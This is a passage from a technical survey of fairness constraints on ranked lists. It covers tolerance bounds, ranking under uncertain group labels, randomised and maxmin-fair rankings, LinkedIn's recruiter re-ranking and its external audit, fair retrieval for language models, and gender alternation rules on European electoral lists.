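The formula shows how the tolerance grows, but its constant is too large for practical use. With two groups and δ = 0.1, γ lets one group fill the whole list until the list has about 62,000 places. The paper also gives a sharper formula for caps that grow in proportion to length, as these do. For a list of 100, this formula gives a tolerance of about 20 places over the full list, but it still sets no effective limit on the first 10 places.

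Limits on expected group counts need some slack. Suppose the only excellent candidate certainly belongs to group A, and every other candidate belongs to A with probability one half. Any prefix of i places that includes the excellent candidate has an expected (i + 1)/2 members of A, half a place above an equal share. A cap without slack would therefore exclude that candidate from every list of even length.

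Could a cleverer method manage with a much smaller tolerance? The proof that it could not uses a pool in which everyone has the same probability of belonging to group C, so the order of the list makes no difference to C's count. With four equal groups that probability is 1/4. A known lower limit on chance variation then says that C exceeds its expected count by a factor of 1 + ε or more, for any ε up to 1, with probability at least

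(1/4) × exp(−2ε² × i/4).

The tolerance must be wide enough to bring this probability down to δ. For δ = 0.1, it must allow at least 3.4 extra places at length 100 and 6.8 at length 400, so the minimum doubles when the length quadruples. Only better information about people's groups can reduce these numbers. The proof covers caps of at most a quarter of the places, which means four or more equal groups. The last row of the earlier table shows the same growth for two groups.

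Finding the best list is also hard, since even checking whether any list meets the loosened caps is NP-hard. The paper's algorithm first solves a linear programme that may split people between places, then rounds the answer to a real list. For example, a table that gives half of each place to the women in score order and half to the men is perfectly balanced, but it can split into one list of only women and one of only men. The algorithm merges such lists step by step instead of choosing one, which slightly lowers the utility and requires a wider tolerance.

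### Tests against guessed labels

Mehrotra and Vishnoi compared their method with three that treat each person's most likely group as true, including the greedy method of Celis and colleagues and LinkedIn's DetGreedy. Each list had 25 places. They scored each list's balance from 0 to 1, using the true labels and checking at every fifth place, with more weight near the top.

| Data | Method using probabilities | Methods using guessed labels |
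|---|---|---|
| Artificial pool, two groups | 0.81 | 0.68 or less |
| Image search results for occupations with a strong gender stereotype | 0.81 | 0.77 or less |
| Chess players, four groups by race and gender | 0.67 | about 0.61 |

In the artificial pool, 40 per cent of the minority labels and 10 per cent of the majority labels were wrong. Constraints based on these guessed labels made the balance worse than the unconstrained score order, which reached 0.75. On the chess data from Ghosh and colleagues, every method improved on the score order. The target there was equal representation of four groups in a pool that was 82 per cent White, so even rough labels moved the list closer to the target. Whether guessed labels do harm therefore depends on both their accuracy and how far the original order is from the target.

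The probabilities in the chess test were poorly calibrated. Only 31 per cent of the players given more than a 75 per cent chance of being non-White men actually were. The method still came out ahead, which suggests it can tolerate some miscalibration, but its score of 0.67 was far below the 0.99 or more that a re-ranker achieved with the true labels.

The advantage also depends on error rates differing between groups. When the share of wrong labels differed by 20 percentage points between two groups, the method's balance score was 12 per cent higher than that of the best guessing methods. The lead fell to 4 per cent at a difference of 10 points and disappeared at 5. In another test with deliberately reversed labels, the method led by more than 6.8 per cent once at least a tenth of the labels were wrong, but scored 3.3 per cent lower than the guessing methods when every label was correct.

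These experiments replaced the large constant in the theorem's tolerance with 1/20, which adds less than a fifth of a place at the end of a balanced list of 25. The results show that balancing expected counts works better than balancing guessed labels, but they do not test the formal guarantee.

### Randomising without labels

A designer with no group labels or probabilities can randomly perturb the score order to try to break up long runs from one group. *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this by drawing lists from the Mallows model. In this model, each pair reversed relative to a central ranking multiplies an order's probability by e^(−θ), which is 0.37 for θ = 1 and 0.61 for θ = 0.5. At θ = 0, every order is equally likely. The system can draw several lists and keep the one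 with the highest nDCG.

In simulations with two groups of five, the noise reduced the number of unbalanced prefixes when the central ranking was lopsided and increased it when the ranking was balanced. The researchers then ranked people in the German Credit data, treating sex and age as known and housing status as unknown, and checked how evenly the lists represented owners, renters and people living rent-free. Re-rankers that balance sex and age do not guarantee balance on housing, and the researchers argue that noise is a reasonable compromise across unrecorded attributes. They leave a formal guarantee to future work.

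As group-blind randomisation adds more noise, each group's expected share of the places also approaches its share of the pool, rather than an equal share. At θ = 0, a group with 20 per cent of the pool would get 20 per cent of the places on average. With a large θ, the list stays close to the central ranking, so the group gets roughly the share that ranking gives it.

Even with groups of equal size, random selection substantially lowers DCG. In the running example, choosing six of the twelve applicants completely at random gives an expected DCG of 264.4, which is 14 per cent below the score order. It gives each group three places only 43 per cent of the time. With correct labels, the rule with d = 1 gives each group three places every time, and its DCG is 1.6 per cent below the score order.

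*Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested systems that retrieve documents for a language model to use in its answers, and measured the share of position-weighted exposure that went to documents about women. The share was 12.5 per cent with the ordinary ranking, 9.4 per cent with a plain random ranker, and 52.3 per cent with a random ranker designed to represent both groups, so randomness alone did not correct a strongly lopsided order. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) reports a similar pattern for classifiers, where training methods that don't use group labels can be reasonably fair but are often less effective than methods that do.

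### Checking a list and collecting labels

A designer may want to audit lists without labelling everyone. Counting a classifier's guesses gives a biased answer even when the classifier is good. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of B's members and mistakes 10 per cent of A's members for B. In a list with 80 from A and 20 from B, it labels 18 + 8 = 26 people as B. An auditor who knows the two rates can correct the estimate:

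(0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20.

The correction fails if the rates differ between the labelled sample and the list, which is likely because a search selects unusual people. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, therefore run the same search on a separate labelled collection and estimate the correction from those results. They tested this on 97 searches of Wikipedia articles, using 10,000 labelled articles to estimate the corrections. Their best method measured fairness more accurately than uncorrected counting for all three attributes (location, gender and the age of the topic). The differences were statistically significant when there were several groups but not when there were two. A simpler correction did worse than uncorrected counting on location, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.013.

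An audit of this kind estimates a group's share of a list without identifying the group's members, so a re-ranker cannot use it to decide whom to move. Ghosh and colleagues see careful collection of labels, within legal limits on holding them, as the alternative to inferring them. The designer then has to choose between recording how people describe themselves and how others see them. Self-description suits a rule about who gets opportunities, but discrimination often depends on perceived identity. Airbnb, for example, uses perceived race when it looks for hosts who turn guests away. Ghosh and colleagues add that if people are reluctant to disclose their group, or someone could misuse the data, designers should ask whether an algorithm should rank these people at all.

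## Unequal treatment inside the tolerance

A list can meet the strictest feasible rule and still give one group much less exposure than the other. In the running example, the best list with d = 1 is A B A B A B. Each group holds three places, but the position weights add up to 1.887 for A's places (1, 3 and 5) and 1.418 for B's (2, 4 and 6), so B gets 75 per cent of A's exposure. With d = 2, the best list is A A B A B A. The totals are then 2.418 and 0.887, so B gets 37 per cent of A's exposure.

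These figures depend on the weights and on the length of the list. If the first two places both have full weight, as in Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula, B gets 92 per cent of A's exposure in the alternating list. With the steeper weight 1/(log2(j) + 1), B gets 66 per cent. Under the usual weights, the difference between the two totals in an alternating list never exceeds 0.64, while the totals keep growing as the list gets longer. B therefore gets 63 per cent of A's exposure in a list of two places, 80 per cent in a list of ten and 95 per cent in a list of a hundred.

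With d = 1, the greedy method gives each odd place to the group whose best remaining member scores higher. The advantage evens out if each group leads in about half of all searches, but if A's best applicants regularly score higher, even by a tenth of a point, A takes the odd place every time. Over a thousand searches like the example, A's exposure totals 1,887 and B's totals 1,418. Each list passes the count test, so an auditor has to add up exposure across searches to see the pattern.

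Other lists that pass are more balanced. The order A B B A B A also meets d = 1 and raises B's exposure to 85 per cent of A's, while DCG falls only from 303.4 to 302.1. No list of six can make exposure more equal with d = 1, because the first place is worth much more than the others. With d = 2, the list A A B B B B also passes, and the exposure totals for A and B are almost equal, at 1.631 and 1.674. But B then holds four of the six places and neither of the first two, and DCG is 4 per cent below that of the best list with d = 2. A designer who wants equal exposure has to constrain exposure directly, since a rule about counts permits lists that give B anywhere from 37 per cent of A's exposure to a nearly equal share.

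### Small tolerances and large stakes

Position weights only roughly measure what people gain from their place in a ranking. If a recruiter always hires the first person on the list, the alternating list gives every job to group A, although the group counts never differ by more than one. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) makes a general version of this argument for yes-or-no decisions about two groups.

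In one model, a college admits or refuses each applicant, who either would or would not complete the degree. Each of the four combinations of decision and outcome has a utility for the applicant. A decision rule is ε-fair if the distance between the two groups' probabilities of these combinations is below a small tolerance ε. The difference between the groups' expected utilities is a sum of differences in probability, each multiplied by a difference in utility. If the groups differ at all in how often the college makes correct admissions or correct refusals, then even under an ε-fair rule, some choice of utilities makes one group's disadvantage larger than any given number. For example, a gap of 0.001 in the chance of a benefit with a utility of 100 million changes expected utility by 100,000.

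The argument works only if the stakes are unlimited. If no difference in utility exceeds K and no difference in probability exceeds ε, the disadvantage is at most 3εK, because the sum has three terms. A similar limit holds for ranked lists. Suppose place j is worth V(j) to its holder, with V decreasing down the list. The difference in total value between two groups is then a sum over prefixes, where each prefix contributes its gap multiplied by the drop in value to the next place (for the full list, the value of the last place). No gap exceeds d and the drops add up to V(1), so the difference is at most d × V(1). With d = 1, one group can be ahead by at most the value of the first place. That is a small part of the total if a recruiter interviews all six people, and all of it if the recruiter hires only the first.

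Groups admitted at equal rates can also have unequal results. Fadina and Schmidt value a completed degree at 170,000 and let the college admit 80 per cent of each group. If the completion rate of the protected group is 20 percentage points lower, its applicants are worse off by 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200 on average. With completion rates of 90 and 70 per cent, a gap of 3,400 remains even if the college admits every applicant from the protected group and still admits 80 per cent of the other. With 1,000 places for 1,250 applicants, 250 of them from the protected group, equal utility would mean admitting about 97 per cent of that group and 76 per cent of the other. A constraint on a ranked list has the same limit, because it doesn't change how well people do once they are selected.

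The paper's second example, about mortgages, contains a mistake. A bank approves 80 per cent of each group. Among approved borrowers, 90 per cent of the protected group repay, compared with 95 per cent of the other group. The paper concludes that the bank should cut the protected group's approval rate to 60 per cent. But by the paper's own figures, an approved applicant from that group can expect 295,000 and a refused one 190,000, so more refusals would make the group worse off. If the repayment rate stays the same, equal utility requires raising the protected group's approval rate to about 86 per cent.

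### Drawing the list at random

A lottery over lists can give both groups the same chance of first place, which no single list can do. In the running example, the system could toss a coin for each consecutive pair of places to decide whether A or B goes first. Every list it draws meets d = 1, and each group has an even chance of every place, so their expected exposure is equal. The expected DCG is 300.9, 0.8 per cent below that of the alternating list. An even draw between A B B A B A and B A A B A B has the same expected DCG and the same equal chances, and it keeps exposure more even within each list. The group behind always gets 85 per cent of the other's exposure, whereas with three coin tosses it can get as little as 75 per cent.

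*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* proposes shuffling the order of the groups, which also works with a tolerance at place k. The system first draws the groups' counts, with every permitted combination equally likely, and then shuffles the order. If each of two groups may hold four to six of ten places, the counts 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4 each have a one-in-three chance. The paper proves that each group's chance of getting any given place is between its floor divided by k and its cap divided by k, here 40 to 60 per cent. In this example it is exactly 50 per cent because the two groups have the same limits, so the slack no longer favours the higher-scoring group.

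When the rules apply at several list lengths, the paper applies the method block by block. Every list still complies, but the paper does not prove that the chances stay within the same limits. In tests on German credit scores and the Indian engineering exam, with floors and caps around each group's share of the pool, the protected group's chance of getting a place was nearly constant down the list. A fixed re-ranking with similar floors and caps had a higher nDCG but put most of the protected group near the bottom.

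A fair chance for the group does not protect every individual in it. If two members of a group have almost equal scores, every method so far always puts the higher scorer first, even if the difference is only an estimation error. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* therefore lets the designer guarantee each person a minimum chance of appearing in each block of places, such as a page. This minimum can reflect uncertainty about the scores, so that someone with a 40 per cent chance of truly being among the best ten gets up to a 40 per cent chance of a place on the first page.

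The method has four steps:

1. A linear programme finds the best probability of each person holding each place, subject to the guarantees and the group limits.
2. The system adds up these probabilities within each block.
3. It turns the result into a lottery over complete assignments of people to blocks, each of which meets the group rule.
4. It draws one assignment and sorts each block by score.

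The third step works because the lottery determines only who is in each block. A lottery over exact positions could produce lists that break the group rule.

For DCG, the expected utility is at least 81 per cent of the best possible with blocks of two, and 64 per cent with blocks of four. The losses measured on artificial data, image search results and chess players were much smaller, with utility at most 6 per cent lower than with the other methods tested. The greedy method for caps always met the group rule, but people's chances fell short of their guarantees by 80 per cent or more on average.

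However, sorting by score within each block brings back the original problem. If A's five members all come first on a first page of ten, B gets 54 per cent of A's exposure there. To avoid this, a designer needs blocks of one or two places or a random order within each block.

### Sharing the loss among individuals

Any group constraint can push people below their place in score order, and a fixed list does this to the same people each time. In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) instead choose a lottery over lists that satisfy the constraint. They pick the lottery that is best for the worst-off person, measured by the average number of places gained or lost. If several lotteries tie, they pick the one that is best for the second worst-off person, and so on.

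In their example, the score order of four men and four women is M M W M M W W W, and from the third place on, the list must meet the equivalent of d = 1. The best fixed order is M M W W M W M W. The third man drops from fourth place to fifth and the fourth man from fifth to seventh. Some man has to lose at least two places in any single list. But the men lose only three places in total, so a lottery can reduce the average loss to three quarters of a place each. The table shows the men's places in the four lists of the lottery. (The paper's second list has its last two people the wrong way round, which would leave the fourth man with an average loss of 1.25, so the table corrects it.)

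| Probability | First man | Second man | Third man | Fourth man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3/16 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Average place | 1.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| Place in score order | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The algorithm finds such a lottery by repeatedly giving more weight to the people who are doing worst, computing the compliant list that suits them best, and adding that list to the mixture. On average, a member of a group never ranks below a lower-scoring member of the same group, although a single draw can reverse their order. In the example, the man with the lowest score ranks first in three draws out of sixteen.

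García-Soriano and Bonchi compared the lottery with the fixed list that was best for the worst-off person, using the top 1,000 men and top 1,000 women in the Indian engineering exam and 1,000 applicants to US law schools. The required share is the minimum share of women in every prefix, with a shortfall of about one place allowed.

| Data | Required share | Worst average loss, lottery | Worst loss, fixed list | Fall in DCG from using the lottery |
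|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering exam | 10% | 27 places | 44 places | 0.3% |
| Engineering exam | 30% | 186 places | 358 places | 0.9% |
| Law schools | 30% | 5.5 places | 10 places | less than 0.01% |

None of the tests required half the places to go to women, so the loss under equal representation could be larger, at least for the exam, where only four of the top 100 were women.

This lottery does not change either group's exposure. In all four lists of the example, the men hold places 1, 2, 5 and 7, and the women get 68 per cent of the men's exposure. The lottery determines which men the constraint disadvantages, and the coin tosses determine which group goes first, so a designer who cares about both needs to build both into the draw.

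Lotteries suit a search that many recruiters repeat, because each candidate's actual share of places then comes close to their chance of getting one. For a single high-stakes decision, *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* warns that a random ranking can be risky and opaque. García-Soriano and Bonchi reply that an institution can publish the possible lists and their probabilities for everyone to check, then make the draw in public. This answers the objection about opacity, but it may not satisfy an applicant who had the highest score and lost a place by chance.

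### When one person fills two floors

Setting minimums on several attributes can make some groups give up better candidates than other groups do. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) gives an example in which a committee of four is chosen from twelve candidates. The committee must have two men and two women, and at least one member of each race.

| Scores | Men | Women |
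|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The committee with the highest total, 373 points, has the two White men, the Black woman with 90 and the Asian woman with 86. It includes the best men and the best White candidates but leaves out the two best women and the best Black and Asian candidates. A committee of the White man with 99, the White woman with 96, a Black man with 91 and the Asian woman with 86 totals 372, one point less, and includes the best woman and a top-scoring Black candidate.

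The imbalance arises because a Black woman counts towards two floors. Choosing her frees a place for another high scorer from a group without a binding floor, so the system selects her over a higher-scoring White woman or Black man. This cannot happen with one attribute and separate groups, because the best list always takes the top members of each group.

Yang and colleagues measure the effect by dividing the lowest score among a group's selected members by the highest score among those left out. A ratio of 1 or more means that nobody left out of the group outscored a selected member. In the first committee, the ratio is above 1 for men and White candidates and 86/96 = 0.90 for women. In the second, it is 0.93 for men and 0.91 for women. In data on 5,110 people from a US health survey, with the number of medical visits as the score and floors for eight racial groups and two age groups, some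 groups had ratios below 0.1, meaning that someone left out had more than ten times the score of a selected member of the same group. Young people and American Indians had the lowest ratios, because a young American Indian counted toward both floors.

The remedy is to find the list whose lowest ratio is as high as possible, then raise the second lowest, and so on. On the health data, this lost 1 to 7 per cent of the maximum utility, on top of the 28 to 34 per cent already lost to the floors. In a similar test on 51 computer science departments, with floors for size and region, the additional loss was 0 to 9 per cent. The problem is NP-hard in general, but standard software solved the largest cases in a few minutes. Balancing can make some groups worse off. In the health data, the White group's result under a related measure fell sharply to allow smaller groups to gain.

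### Scores that are less reliable for one group

An equal number of places may not give qualified people an equal chance if a model has much more information about one group than another. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, give the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 chance. It cannot distinguish among the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 0.1 chance. These probabilities are correct on average for each group, and imply 990 qualified majority applicants and 200 qualified minority applicants. The staff read applications in list order and admit everyone they find to be qualified until the places run out. The table gives the expected results of four ways of ordering the list.

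| Order of reading | Majority read | Minority read | Qualified majority applicants admitted | Qualified minority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 | 0 | 51% | 0% |
| In proportion to group size | 543 | 109 | 49% | 5% |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 45% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity | 462 | 840 | 42% | 42% |

Equal representation does far better for the minority here than either sorting or proportional shares, but a qualified minority applicant still has little more than half the chance of a qualified majority applicant. The equal-opportunity rule that Rastogi and Joachims propose requires every prefix to contain the same fraction of each group's expected number of qualified people. Its additive tolerance, δ, is the largest difference between the two fractions at any length. To keep δ small, their algorithm fills each place with whichever group's best remaining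 candidate leaves the fractions closer together. They prove that the resulting list includes close to the most qualified people possible for any list with the same δ.

The two rules can also give the same result. In another of their examples, 17 people with full medical records and 8 with few records are candidates for a trial, and each group has four eligible members on average. Both rules give two of the first four places to each group. The four people chosen include 3.0 eligible people on average, compared with 3.2 when shares are proportional to group size and 3.3 when candidates are sorted by probability.

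This fairness requires more reading. In the college example, staff read about 1,300 applications to fill the places, compared with 1,000 under equal representation and 556 when they read in order of probability. The extra reading also produces information about the group for which the model's predictions are least informative, and a model trained on the results could make sharper predictions in the next round.

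The equal-opportunity rule relies on more assumptions than equal representation does. The probabilities must be right on average within each group, each person may belong to only one group, and the readers must be able to recognise a qualified applicant. A bias that multiplies all of one group's probabilities by the same factor does no harm, because the factor cancels when the rule compares fractions. A bias that subtracts the same amount from everyone, or that affects only some members of the group, does not cancel. Equal representation sets the number of places for each group without using the scores, so none of these errors can change its counts.

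## Use in hiring search, retrieval and election law

LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters is the best-documented use of a representation constraint in a working product. Recruiters enter the skills and experience they want, and the system returns a ranked list of members. For each search, Geyik and colleagues set the target gender shares to those among all members who meet the recruiter's criteria. This target is proportional, so it matches equal representation only when half of the qualified members are women.

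This choice treats everyone who meets the criteria as qualified, so proportional shares give a qualified man and a qualified woman the same chance of a place near the top. Geyik and colleagues also found the rule easier to explain than a statistical test such as FA\*IR's, because a recruiter who knows the gender balance of a talent pool sees the same balance in the results. The rule allows slack only for rounding to whole places.

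LinkedIn applies the constraint after scoring, so engineers can change the scoring model without redesigning the constraint. Other rules applied after scoring, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company, could upset a balance built into the scores.

### Skew and the 2018 test

Geyik and colleagues measure a group's departure from its target by its skew:

skew at k = ln(group's share of the first k places / group's target share)

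A group has zero skew when it holds exactly its target share and negative skew when it holds less. If men hold 20 of the first 100 places and their target is 40 per cent, their skew is ln(0.5) = −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, the base-ten logarithm.) MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group. With two groups and equal targets, a proportion tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a MinSkew of ln(0.8) = −0.22.

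Skew is hard to interpret on short lists. It is undefined when a group has no places, as in the top three of a list that opens A A A. It also counts unavoidable rounding as unfairness. If two groups each have a target of one half, the most balanced list of 25 places has 13 from one group and 12 from the other, which gives a MinSkew of −0.04.

In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw lists in score order, and the other half saw lists that the DetGreedy algorithm had re-ranked.

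| Measure | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which both genders met their floors at every length | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew over the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent, and messages that candidates accepted | baseline | within 1% of baseline |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77 per cent of its target share, or about 39 places in the first 100 if the target was 50. After re-ranking, it had 99 per cent of its target share. The paper does not explain the remaining 5 per cent of searches. They may have had too few candidates of one gender, since DetGreedy's guarantee for two groups assumes an adequate supply.

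The difference in messages was not statistically significant, and LinkedIn extended the system to all users of the product. The test is good evidence that recruiters found the lists no less useful, at least over three weeks. But a message is an early step in hiring, and the test did not measure who got interviews or jobs.

MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021) suggests one reason why ranking by score had favoured men. LinkedIn's matching algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter, and men tend to pursue new openings more aggressively. Part of the men's lead therefore reflected eagerness to change jobs rather than ability to do them. LinkedIn built a second program to counteract this bias.

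### Whether LinkedIn still uses it

LinkedIn has not published a later test of the same kind. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, examined the system without the company's knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and collected the rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred gender from first names, and their labels matched 95 per cent of those in a manual check of 5,700 profiles.

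Women had less than their share of the first 25 places, the first page of results, in nearly every search for which the auditors could see most of the pool. The shortfall shrank lower in the ranking and almost disappeared by place 75. On twelve searches with almost complete pools, MinSkew was significantly below LinkedIn's published figure of −0.011 at places 25, 50, 75 and 100. Rounding accounts for some of this at place 25, but women's skew at the very top stayed well below −0.011 after the auditors subtracted the best value possible with whole numbers of candidates.

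In some of these searches, women's skew fell to about −1.5, meaning they had 22 per cent of their target share. LinkedIn's 2019 rule should make this impossible. If a group's floor at some list length is one place, its exact share is less than two places, so meeting the floor gives it more than half its target. With higher floors, the fraction is larger. A group that has any places and meets its floor therefore never has a skew below −0.69. Wrong gender labels or a misjudged target could produce some lower values, but the simplest explanation is that the lists broke the 2019 floors near the top.

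Behzad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some re-ranking that takes account of gender, because the imbalance shrinks down the list. This is weak evidence, because a list in plain score order would show a similar pattern. Their target was women's share of the whole pool, which every ranking must reach by the last place, and most of the eight most complete pools had fewer than 200 people. They also saw jumps in skew at page boundaries, which are more direct evidence of some page-by-page adjustment.

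The audit is also limited because it used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that hides people too far from the searcher's network. The full version may behave differently. According to Behzad and colleagues' summary of LinkedIn's more recent publications, the company prefers corrections that do not need demographic data and uses such data cautiously where it is justified. The public record therefore shows that LinkedIn deployed the constraint in 2019, but not whether it still runs.

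The audit also found an inequality that no rule about a single list can detect. Behzad and colleagues repeated searches over five days and counted how many people in the first day's top 25 or top 50 had dropped out on a later day. Women dropped out about 7 percentage points more often than men. A list can contain ten women every day even if each of them stays in view for less time than the men.

### Documents retrieved for a language model

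In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system also chooses documents for a language model to use in answering a question. The constraint then affects which people or viewpoints the answer mentions.

*Towards FairRAG* tested this with 4,800 Wikipedia articles, half about women and half about men, from 48 fields of work. The questions asked for up to five role models or influential people in a field. For each question, the system found 50 candidate articles, chose five and gave the first 100 words of each to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model had to name people from those articles and cite the article for each person. One method, called forced exposure, chose roughly equal numbers of articles about women and men. Each method ran 80 times.

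| Method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of the articles cited | People correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, weighted by relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random, steered towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Forced exposure more than doubled women's share but left it far below half, mainly because the rule applies only at place five. A list with three articles about men followed by two about women satisfies the rule, but the last two places carry only 27.7 per cent of the total position weight. A rule with d = 1 at every length would guarantee each gender at least 36 per cent. In at least one run, forced exposure also produced a list with no articles about women, perhaps because the 50 candidates included too few.

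With this method, the share of correct citations stayed about the same, but that share only measures whether the people in the answer come from the articles supplied. An article about a minor figure counts as much as one about a leading figure, so the experiment cannot show whether the answers became less useful.

Women's share of citations was higher than their share of exposure under all four methods. A model that receives five short extracts may use all of them, so position weights designed for human readers may overstate how much order matters here. The paper tested only one model and one list length, so the result could change with longer lists or other models.

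### Spain's party lists

Election laws contain some of the oldest written tolerances for ranked lists. In elections to Spain's Congress, each party presents an ordered list in each constituency, and voters choose a whole list. If a party wins three seats, its first three candidates take them. The number of seats isn't known in advance, so a rule about the balance of elected members has to hold at every prefix of the list.

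Spain's first rule, set by a 2007 law, required each sex to make up at least 40 per cent of the candidate list and at least 40 per cent of every block of five places (BOE, 2007). If the last block was shorter than five, its numbers had to be as close to equal as possible. According to a digest from the Gobierno de Aragón, a regional government, the same rules applied separately to the list of substitutes.

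The 40 per cent minimum meant that every full block of five had two or three candidates of each sex. The gap between the sexes could grow by one with each full block, to 6–4 after ten places and 12–8 after twenty, which is a proportion tolerance of 0.1. The gap could be larger within a block. A list could open with three men, so a party that won three seats would elect only men. If the second block also opened with three men, the split after eight places would be 6–2, a gap of four.

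The preamble to the law that replaced this rule, BOE's *Ley Orgánica 2/2024, de 1 de agosto, de representación paritaria* (2024), gives the results. Women won 44 per cent of the seats in Congress in 2019 and 44.3 per cent in 2023. They won 46 per cent of council seats in the 2019 local elections and 23 of Spain's 54 seats in the European Parliament. Men were slightly ahead on the lists and further ahead among those elected, as one would expect if parties placed the extra man in a block near the top. The figures include no comparison with elections without a quota, so they do not show how much of women's share the quota produced.

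Since 2024, Spanish law has required women and men to alternate down the whole list, continuing from the main candidates into the substitutes. Alternation satisfies d = 1 but is stricter, since it allows only two of the eight patterns that d = 1 allows for six places. For example, the law forbids the order man, woman, woman, man, which meets d = 1.

The law relaxes the rule for small towns, where parties may struggle to find candidates. Towns with up to 3,000 residents are exempt. In towns with 3,001 to 5,000, each sex must make up between 40 and 60 per cent of the list, but the names can appear in any order. Regional parliaments may set other rules if these also aim at equal representation. An earlier Basque rule, quoted by Spain's Constitutional Court, required women to make up at least half of the list and at least half of every six names. Like FA\*IR, it set a minimum for one group and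 no maximum.

The 2024 law has a general exception that permits more than 60 per cent women on some public bodies. Junta Electoral Central (2025), the national electoral board, ruled that this exception does not apply to candidate lists, because parties could otherwise defeat the law by manipulating the order of candidates. The board also ruled that the list must describe each candidate as a man or a woman, as on the national identity card, so a non-binary candidate appears under one of the two. A party whose list breaks the rule has 48 hours to correct it.

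### Belgium, France and a comparison

Article 117bis of Belgium's Electoral Code limits the difference between the numbers of men and women on a list to one and requires the first two candidates to be of different sexes. The rule therefore applies d = 1 at the end of the list, with an extra check at place two. It sets no limit between these points, so a list of ten can start with a man and a woman, followed by four men and then four women. Belgian voters may also choose individual candidates, which makes the order less decisive than in Spain.

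French law limits the difference between the numbers of men and women to one on lists for the European Parliament and the Senate, but it also requires alternation, which makes the limit redundant. For municipal elections, a 2000 law required equal numbers in each block of six, and a 2007 law replaced the blocks with alternation. France and Spain both made this change because their block rules allowed a list to open with three men.

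The table shows what each rule allows on a list of ten.

| Rule | Where it applies | Largest gap allowed | First candidate of the other sex by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation (Spain since 2024, France) | Every place | 1 | 2 |
| Spain from 2007 to 2024 | Blocks of five and whole list | 4 | 4 |
| French municipal lists under the 2000 law | Blocks of six and whole list | 3 | 4 |
| Belgium | Place two and whole list | 4 | 2 |
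| Spanish towns of 3,000 to 5,000 | Whole list | 6 | 7 |

Alternating men and women on a party list still favors whichever sex goes first. If a party puts a man at the top of its list in twenty constituencies and wins one seat in each, it elects twenty men, even though every list alternates. The same happens in hiring when the higher-scoring group gets the extra place in every search. A legislature could limit the difference between the number of lists headed by men and the number headed by women, applying the constraint across lists as well as within them. On a single national list, such as Spain's for the European Parliament, alternation alone keeps the numbers of men and women each party elects within one of each other.

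Spain's constitutional court upheld the 40 per cent minimum in 2008, and in 2011 it upheld an alternation rule for Andalusia's regional elections. It held that the measures made equality effective in political representation and did not infringe it. That reasoning concerns candidates whom parties nominate, so an employer cannot rely on it.

### Limits in US employment law

US law compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates. In the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, federal agencies said they would generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. An employer could still defend the method as job-related.

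For two groups of equal size, the four-fifths rule is the same as a proportion tolerance of 0.056 at the final cut-off, since the smaller count must be at least 4/9 of the total. This is very strict on a short list, where splits of 6–4 and even 4–3 fail. Under the guidelines, however, a large difference in selection rates may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

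The four-fifths rule can conflict with equal representation when groups have different numbers of applicants. If 80 men and 20 women apply and five of each are shortlisted, the men's selection rate is a quarter of the women's, below the required four-fifths. Selecting equal numbers satisfies the rule only if the smaller group has at least four-fifths as many applicants as the larger one. A proportional shortlist of eight men and two women satisfies it because both selection rates are 10%.

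Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores, set different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct adverse impact. If a ranking comes from such a test, re-ranking by group is hard to distinguish from altering the results, even with a wide tolerance. It is safer to change the test or the criteria before using them, and for job-related reasons.

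It is less clear whether a score that software calculates from an online profile counts as a test. Behzad and colleagues cite an unresolved lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, as a sign that the law on digital hiring is uncertain. A constraint also creates a risk of lawsuits from the applicants it displaces. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof to show discrimination.

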